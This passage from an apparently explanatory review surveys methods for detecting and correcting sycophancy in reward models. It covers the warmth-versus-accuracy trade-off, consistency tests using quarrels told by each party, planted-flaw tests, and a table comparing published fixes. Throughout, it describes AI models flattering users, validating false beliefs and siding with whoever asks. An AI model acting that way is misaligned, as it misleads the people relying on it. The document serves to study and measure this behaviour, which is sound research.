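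Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting reward models or training on comparisons, most of which targeted length bias. None came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made true quality worse in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the survey's own retests. Twelve improved a policy, but their developers did not track enough other features. The published results for the other 13 don't show how the correction itself affected a policy's quality.

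### Check that warmth and helpfulness survive

An assistant could stop flattering people by becoming cold, and many sycophancy tests would count that as an improvement. Good evidence links warmth to sycophancy in current models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared each with its original in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and the trade-off was worst when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

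The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but one trained to be warm might call coughing "an interesting response". In a regression in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the estimated effect of warm training on errors was about twice as large when the user stated a belief as it was on the original questions. This suggests that the problem is more than a general loss of accuracy.

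The researchers made the models warmer by training them to imitate warm conversations, without using a reward model. The study therefore shows that training for warmth can increase sycophancy, but not that reducing sycophancy must make an assistant cold. That worry is still reasonable, because a reward model may have learned to associate warmth with sycophancy.

A developer can check for agreement bias by scoring four answers about the oak: a warm correction, a cold correction, a warm endorsement and a cold endorsement. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for truth, 1.5 for warmth and nothing for agreement. The warm endorsement scores 1.5 and beats the cold correction, which scores 1. A test with only those two answers would suggest agreement bias, though the endorsement wins only because of its tone. The warm correction scores 2.5 and beats both, so the policy needs to learn to correct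 people kindly. Removing the reward for warmth would let the reward model pass the two-answer test, but it would no longer reward a quality that users have good reason to want.

Helpfulness needs to be measured separately, for example by whether people complete a task or make a better decision. Satisfaction ratings aren't enough, because flattery raises them. Users are the right judges of warmth, though. For example, someone who wrote about a bereavement can best say whether the reply was kind, even if somebody else has to check its facts.

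### Use a standard that does not share the raters' bias

If raters like agreement too much, a reward model that matches them perfectly has the same bias. So the majority human judgment that Bharadwaj and colleagues used is an unsafe standard, and the language-model judges they tested preferred flattery even more often. Lamparth and colleagues say that the judge should not use the same specification as the reward, because it would then tend to score highly whatever the reward scores highly.

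The developer can check factual claims with an answer key, a proof checker or experts who have time to look things up. Later outcomes can help check advice that has consequences. Moral judgments and matters of quality often can't be checked in either way, but the developer can still test whether the reward model treats them consistently.

A developer can test a reward model on a set of quarrels, each told once by each party, with the teller asking for support. Both versions should contain the same facts, because a new fact could justify a different answer. Suppose the reward model prefers the answer that sides with the teller 70% of the time for each party. Then it sides with both parties in at least 40% of the quarrels, since 70 + 70 − 100 = 40. If the two parties make incompatible claims, the model must be wrong about at least one of them, and the developer doesn't have to decide which.

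To test how a reward model handles praise of someone's work, the developer can plant a flaw in the work so that there is a known fact to check against. For example, they might add a paragraph that contradicts an essay's conclusion, then compare the scores of a comment that points out the contradiction and one that doesn't. The first comment should score higher, however proud the user is of the essay. For contested claims, the developer can add a good argument to one message and only insistence to another. The argument should affect the scores much more than the insistence does.

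Consistency tests must be paired with tests that have known right answers, because a reward model can be consistent and still wrong. A model that always gave higher scores to answers blaming the storyteller would never endorse both parties, and one that scored every answer the same would pass every consistency test. Outside opinion can also help a little. The Reddit forum's verdicts come from people who aren't the ones seeking approval, though they have usually heard only one side and may share a prejudice.

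### How published fixes compare

The table covers eight fixes that apply to a reward or to the judgments behind it. "Tested" means that the published results include the measurement for agreement. "Partly" means that they include a narrower version, such as one that uses only false claims or a single level of optimisation. The table omits the adversarial methods by Bukharin and colleagues and by Pathmanathan and Huang because neither team tested its method on agreement.

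| Fix | Only the user's opinion changes | Wrongful disagreement | New forms of agreement | Hard optimisation | Other biases | Warmth and helpfulness | Independent standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings (Liang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Partly | Tested |
| Probe penalty (Papadatos and Freedman) | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |
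| Deleted direction (Fein and colleagues) | Partly | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| CARD (Ng and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| DIR (Li and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Partly |
| Reward from named parts (Mohsin and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | Tested | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Partly |
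| Comparison with a neutral answer (*From Constitutions to Control*) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |
| Counterfactual flattery (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Partly | Not tested |

Fein and colleagues ran the most complete test of wrongful disagreement, and their fix failed it. Some of the other fixes may look better only because nobody has tested them as thoroughly. Mohsin and colleagues tested the widest range of new forms of agreement and got mixed results. Nobody has fully tested how any of the eight fixes performs under hard optimisation or affects other biases or warmth.

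According to Lamparth and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman tested the probe penalty by sampling up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. With one reward model, choosing from more comments increased sycophancy, and the penalty turned the increase into a decrease. With a second reward model, sycophancy fell even without the penalty, and adding the penalty lowered it further. Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure the quality of the chosen comments, so their results don't show whether the penalty favoured honest criticism or just harsher comments.

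Cost explains only some of the gaps. Collecting new human judgments is expensive, but scoring fixed answers under different user messages and running best-of-N with a small policy are both cheap. Lamparth and colleagues ran each experiment either through a commercial interface or on a single rented GPU.
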